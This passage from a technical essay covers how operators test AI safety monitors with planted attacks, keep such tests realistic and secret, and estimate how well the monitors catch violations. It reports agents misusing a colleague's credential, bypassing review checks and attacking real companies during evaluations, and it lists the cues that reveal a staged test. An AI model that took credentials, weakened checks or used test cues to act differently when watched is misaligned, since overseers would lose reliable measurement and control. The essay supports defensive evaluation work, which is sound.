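When a model invents a seeded attack, it also invents the company, the code and the user, and any of these can contain a cue that this is a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead starts from a real coding session, cut at a suitable point. From there, a second model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the server rejects the agent's own credential, and a nearby file contains a colleague's valid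 one that nobody has told the agent to use.

A judge model compared 90 of these continued sessions with other real sessions and picked the continued one as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the untouched originals 43% of the time and tests built from scratch 29% of the time. This is good evidence that a real opening helps. But the judge read each transcript as a whole, so the real opening may have made up for a less convincing ending. The 90 continuations also came from only ten sessions. One agent remarked that a made-up identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

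Lim and Neo tested agents. To test a monitor in this way, operators would keep the continuations in which the agent misbehaved, and these can be rare. Agents misused the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, so collecting 100 such violations would take about 1,700 to 10,000 continuations. Writing the violation in by hand requires far less sampling but may bring back a cue that the session is a test.

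Transcripts of real incidents need no staging, but there are few of them, and engineers have usually studied them closely before anyone turns them into tests. Real sessions and incidents also contain people's private data, and replacing the names with invented ones can create the kind of cue that makes a test recognisable.

Operators can also revise an artificial test until it looks real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model write several versions of each step in a test, improve them in response to criticism, and keep the most realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the resulting test as more realistic than a real transcript in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 2% to 7%. Tests that looked just like real use would score 50%. The same model chose the most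 realistic version of each step and judged the result, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

The extra computation was about what it would take to run the original test for 235 turns instead of 30. The revised tests also drifted from what they were meant to test. In a seeded attack, such drift could make the violation so mild that "pass" becomes the right verdict, so someone has to confirm that each revised case still contains a violation.

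### Using the same route and metadata as live traffic

A realistic transcript can still reach the monitor in an unrealistic way. It might come from an account with no other activity, arrive at the same minute every night, or lack the system messages that surround live sessions. The remedy is to insert planted cases where real traffic enters, with ordinary accounts and timing, and to withhold any field the monitor doesn't need. This takes engineering work and access to live systems.

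Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the effect of running the agent inside the same software that developers use for coding agents, with its usual system prompt, tool descriptions and reminders. In this setup, Sonnet 4.6 chose the test as more realistic 21% of the time on coding tests, up from 9%. Opus 4.8's rate rose only from 2% to 3%, presumably because it relied mostly on other cues.

Operators can vary the task and the environment separately to find out whether the cues are in one or the other. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected real coding sessions from the institute's own staff for this purpose. A monitor's operators could run an invented task in the real environment and a real task in the test environment. If only the second looks staged, they should fix the environment before rewriting any attacks.

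### Single use and a secret reserve

Old tests become less useful because people use the results to change the monitor. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) checked a model for hidden misbehaviour by asking it questions such as "What is 2+2?" from a pool of ten. They warn that someone could train a model to answer such questions normally and misbehave on real ones, and suggest choosing questions adaptively. Engineers who kept retraining a monitor on the same ten attacks could accidentally cause a similar problem, where the monitor catches those attacks but misses others.

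If operators use each test once and then retire it, no later monitor can benefit from having been fitted to that test. Operators then need a constant supply of new tests, which comes to 1,200 a year if they use a hundred a month.

A secret reserve is a set of tests that is never used to train, tune or choose a monitor. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of an analysis. Work on a monitor doesn't end, so operators might instead run the reserve once a quarter and tell the engineers only whether recall was above an agreed level. This reduces the influence of the test results on the choice of monitor but doesn't quite eliminate it, because an engineer who keeps changing the monitor until it passes is using the reserve to choose it.

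If the monitor fails, the engineers should read the cases it missed, but someone then has to replace those cases. Until the engineers read them, the operators are holding back attacks that could improve the monitor, which is a real drawback if the attacks are good.

A separate team should write the reserve tests and hold the answers, because engineers who have seen the tests may unintentionally design the monitor around them. The quality division in Houston's crime laboratory does both jobs. This separation makes faults slower to diagnose, but the team can help by describing the type of attack the monitor missed without sharing the transcript. There is little direct evidence that this arrangement improves AI monitors.

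Secrecy also means keeping the tests out of training data. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. If a company publishes its seeded attacks, the model behind its next monitor may therefore have been trained on them.

The harm from reusing tests depends on how people use the results. Suppose operators measure k monitors on n tests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the error in the scores as roughly √(log k / n) if the monitors were all designed without looking at the tests. If each design depends on earlier results, the error can grow to √(k/n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) confirm that this is the worst case for yes-or-no verdicts in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Going from 20 monitors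 to 80 would double the possible error in this case, but increase it by about a fifth if the monitors were all designed without looking at the tests.

Reusing tests usually does less damage in practice, partly because successive models tend to make similar mistakes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of runs where software chose a model's settings by their results on validation data. Operators who only compare a few prompts can therefore reuse tests more freely than those who train a monitor on the attacks it missed.

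### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues published a formal way to limit what repeated use gives away, in *The reusable holdout*. Applied to a monitor, it needs an open set of planted tests, which engineers may use as they like, and a reserve that only a gatekeeper program can read. The procedure, called Thresholdout, works like this:

1. An engineer submits a new version of the monitor, and the program computes its recall on both sets.
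2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the open-set figure. It adds some random noise to the threshold so that the engineer can't work out exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the reserve figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering and the operators need a new reserve.

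For example, if a prompt flags 92% of the open tests and 90% of the reserve, the engineer sees "92%" and learns only that the two rates roughly agree. If another prompt flags 96% of the open tests and 84% of the reserve, the engineer might see "85%", and this answer uses up one unit of the budget. The method uses ideas from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any member, so the engineer learns too little about individual tests to fit a monitor to them.

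Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data with random answers, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 cases, with 10,000 useless attributes. An analyst who kept the attributes that happened to match the answers in both sets, and combined 500 of them, built a classifier that scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout. The same analyst was not misled when using Thresholdout.

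The formal guarantee requires far more tests than a monitor's operators will have. Suppose they want 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within ten points of the truth, with a budget of ten failures. By the theorem in the companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they would need about 14 million reserved tests. The proof's bound is very conservative, as the experiment with 10,000 cases suggests. Operators with a few hundred tests can still use a gatekeeper that reveals little and counts failures, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't give them the formal guarantee.

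Thresholdout also does not protect against a cue that the open set and the reserve share. If every attack in both sets takes place at a company with a made-up name, a monitor that flags such names will score well on both, and the program will report no problem. It protects only against fitting to particular tests, so operators still need other ways to check whether the tests as a group differ from real violations.

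### Running a fixed set beside a fresh one

Operators need to run the same tests every month to detect drift, because a changed score on new tests may mean only that the new tests are harder. But repeated tests are easier to recognise, so operators can also run a fresh set each month to check that recognition hasn't distorted scores on the repeated ones. Engineers can then use the fresh tests for tuning.

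Looking at the two scores together narrows down what has changed:

| Fixed set | Fresh set | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The monitor or its connection has got worse | Rerun the previous version on both sets |
| Steady | Falls | The fresh tests are harder, or agents now misbehave in new ways | Run the previous version on the fresh set |
| Rises | Steady | Tuning has fitted the monitor to the fixed set | Compare both versions on a second fresh set |
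| Falls | Steady | The monitor now judges some old cases differently | Read the cases whose verdicts changed |

Comparing the results with those of a frozen copy of an earlier monitor makes them much more useful. Suppose the old version catches 85% of the fixed set and 78% of the fresh one, while the new version catches 95% and 78%. The fresh tests are harder for both versions, so the new version's 17-point gap is weak evidence by itself. But the gap has widened by ten points because the new version improved only on the fixed set.

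*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used a fresh set in this way, giving language models new problems that matched an old benchmark. Phi-2's score fell from 56.9% to 49.5%, while Llama 2 70B's fell only from 53.8% to 51.6%. Both models answered the same new problems, so greater difficulty can't easily explain all of Phi-2's drop.

Safety filters can differ even more. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, new prompts lowered Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy by 57 points but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's by only 6.5. Overfitting may explain some of that difference, or Granite may just handle harmful requests in professional language better. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data. F1 combines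 recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On 200 unseen examples the detector's F1 was zero, so it correctly flagged none of the harmful ones.

Comparing old tests with slightly changed versions of them is fairer than comparing them with unrelated new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark and on modified versions of the same tasks. The models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the modified versions. For a monitor, a tester could keep the violation and change the company, the programming language and the file names. The modified tasks might still be somewhat harder, so a frozen monitor is useful here too.

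Operators need about 200 old tests and 200 fresh ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% recall on the old tests and 80% on the fresh ones. If recall on the fresh tests is 85% instead, they need nearly 700 of each.

### Harmless twins

A harmless twin copies the staging of a seeded attack but leaves out the violation. If the attack shows an agent at an invented company sending an access key to an outside server, the twin might show the same agent at the same company sending the key there at the user's request. A monitor that has learned to flag the staging will flag the twin too.

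The result gives a rough estimate of test recognition. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the attacks, 30% of their twins and 1% of ordinary harmless traffic. If it flags every case whose staging it recognises, it recognises about 29% of the staged cases. By the earlier formula, its recall on the attacks it doesn't recognise as staged, and therefore on real violations, is about 86%. If it recognised 60% of the staged cases, the same 90% score would imply a recall of 75% on real violations.

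Twins can miss a monitor that responds to staging only when the case also contains something suspicious. To catch this, testers need four versions of a case, with and without the violation, and with and without the suspected cue. If the monitor flags a smaller share of violations without the cue, the cue affects its decisions even if every twin passes. The same comparison detects a monitor that dismisses staged attacks, because it will flag a larger share of violations without the cue.

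Lim and Neo's method produces many twins as a by-product. In 94 to 99 of every 100 continuations with the colleague's credential, the agent left the credential alone. These transcripts have the same simulated user and made-up command results as those with the violation. Someone should check that the agent did nothing else wrong in them.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built 1,644 twins for a slightly different purpose. Each starts like a transcript in which an agent carries out a harmful request, but then the agent refuses. One monitor still flagged 79% of them, which suggests that it reacted much more to the request than to what the agent did. Some of these flags may have been correct, though, because Pramod and colleagues cut each harmful transcript at three points, and in the later cuts the agent could already have taken a harmful step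 before it refused. A twin meant to reveal test recognition has to be harmless throughout.

### Training a classifier to spot planted cases

The classifier described earlier, which labels transcripts as planted or real, can help operators find cues that distinguish the two. If it is accurate on new transcripts, they can check which features it relied on and remove those differences.

A monitor can reliably recognise some tests even when its overall accuracy is close to chance. In *OSynth* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 50 real and 50 synthetic meeting transcripts one at a time and classified 59% of them correctly. It recognised all 50 real meetings and nine synthetic ones, so whenever it called a transcript synthetic, it was right. A monitor with that ability could recognise 18% of its tests without mistaking real traffic for a test. Human raters who spotted synthetic excerpts mentioned agendas that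 were spelled out too fully, people who almost never talked over each other, and unusually clean changes of topic. Seeded attacks might be too tidy in similar ways.

A comparison of planted and real transcripts has to control for incidental differences such as length. *PersonaForge* (2026) matched the number of turns and the formatting before asking annotators to tell simulated users from real ones, and they were right 51.6% of the time. This is a fair test of the writing, but if operators don't match the transcripts they plant in the same way, the monitor can still use length and formatting to recognise them. With only 64 transcripts, the annotators' true accuracy could also be anywhere from about 39% to 64%.

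The greatest difficulty is finding natural violations. If the classifier compares planted violations with ordinary traffic, it will learn to detect the misconduct, so it needs natural violations for comparison. The final test alone requires about 100 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing. Operators have few, and those were all noticed by a monitor or a person, so they may differ from the violations that everyone missed.

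A partial solution is to check whether a classifier can tell harmless twins from ordinary harmless sessions, since both are plentiful and neither contains a violation. If it can, something in the staging differs from ordinary sessions, such as the simulated user's style. This comparison can't detect a cue in the violation itself, such as an agent that explains its bad intentions more fully than a real one would.

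### Random audits and other checks that plant nothing

In a random audit, people read a random sample of the traffic that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI, for example, reviewed 5% of such traffic. The drawback is that people have to read a lot.

Suppose one item in 100,000 contains a violation and the monitor catches half of all violations. It then misses about five in every million items, so reviewers have to read about 200,000 unflagged items to find each miss. At five minutes an item, that takes nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. One miss is also very poor evidence about recall, because the expected number of misses in a sample of that size could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to more than five.

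Audits take far less work when misconduct is common. An August 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions found that agents had seriously weakened or bypassed the checks on their own work in 1.9% of them, for instance by merging code without the required review. If a monitor caught half of these cases, an auditor would find about one miss per 100 unflagged sessions.

The study also shows why such figures need careful interpretation. A language model did most of the reading, and the researchers had a second model challenge each severe finding. This reduces false alarms but can't reveal cases that the first model missed. Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, whose sessions had unusually explicit review rules, so the number of independent examples was far smaller than the total. The researchers also found omissions hard to catch, because showing that an agent never ran a required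 review means checking the whole transcript.

Reviewers can save time by reading more of the traffic that seems likely to contain violations. If half of the misses are in the top 1% of scores among unflagged items, reviewers reading that 1% will find about one miss per 4,000 items, compared with one per 200,000 across all unflagged items. To estimate the total number of misses, they divide the number found in each group by the fraction of that group they read, then add the results. They still need to read a random sample of low-scoring items, because a monitor that has learned to rely on a cue may give real violations very low scores.

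A second monitor can also narrow the search for missed violations. Suppose it runs on a million items, raises false alarms on 1% of them and catches three of the five violations that the first monitor missed. People would read about 10,000 items to find those three, or about 3,300 per violation. The second monitor should use a model from a different company and preferably read different parts of the transcript, or it may miss the same cases. Capture-recapture can then estimate how many violations both monitors missed.

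Finally, some violations are discovered later, through a customer's complaint or a broken system. Operators should run the transcript through both the version of the monitor that was live at the time and the current one, and record both verdicts before anyone adjusts anything. This takes very little work. But the sample will be small and will mostly contain violations with visible consequences, so it can't show how the monitor handles an agent that quietly copied a file and did no damage.

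### Side effects of planting

If a planted alert reaches the people who respond to emergencies, they may shut down a cluster or cut off a customer over something that never happened. Someone outside the response team should hold the list of planted cases and be reachable at any hour. Responders would check with that person whether the alert is planted just before they do anything hard to undo. If they check as soon as the alert arrives, the test measures little of their response.

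Frequent false emergencies can also make responders assume that the next one is a test. Most tests can stop at the last automatic stage, which reduces this risk and saves reviewers' time because fewer planted cases reach people. For a team that reads about 50 cases a week, as at Anthropic, ten planted ones would take up a fifth of its work.

A staged violation can cause harm if parts of it are real. Inserting a recorded transcript is safer than having an agent misbehave on live systems, and any access keys in the transcript should not work. If testers need an agent to act, they should check the network connection themselves rather than rely on the instructions that describe it, because Anthropic's agents attacked real companies in evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. An automatic block should stop a honeypot code change that weakens monitoring from being merged, even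 if the reviewer approves it.

Planted transcripts also stay in the company's logs, where someone searching for incidents may later count them as real, or an engineer may unknowingly use them as training data. Checking the list of planted cases prevents both mistakes, but neither the monitor nor the agents should be able to read that list. If a staged violation appears under a real employee's account, the employee should have agreed beforehand, and someone should clear the record afterwards.

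Auditors can become known too. At San Francisco airport, staff described the undercover testers to one another, and an AI monitor could learn that a certain account only submits attacks. Testers can change accounts and ask ordinary teams to submit some cases for them. They should also bring in new test authors, since a small group's habits can become a cue even when its accounts change. New authors will probably write easier or harder tests than the old ones, which could look like drift. Operators should therefore run some of the old authors' tests alongside the new ones for a few months.
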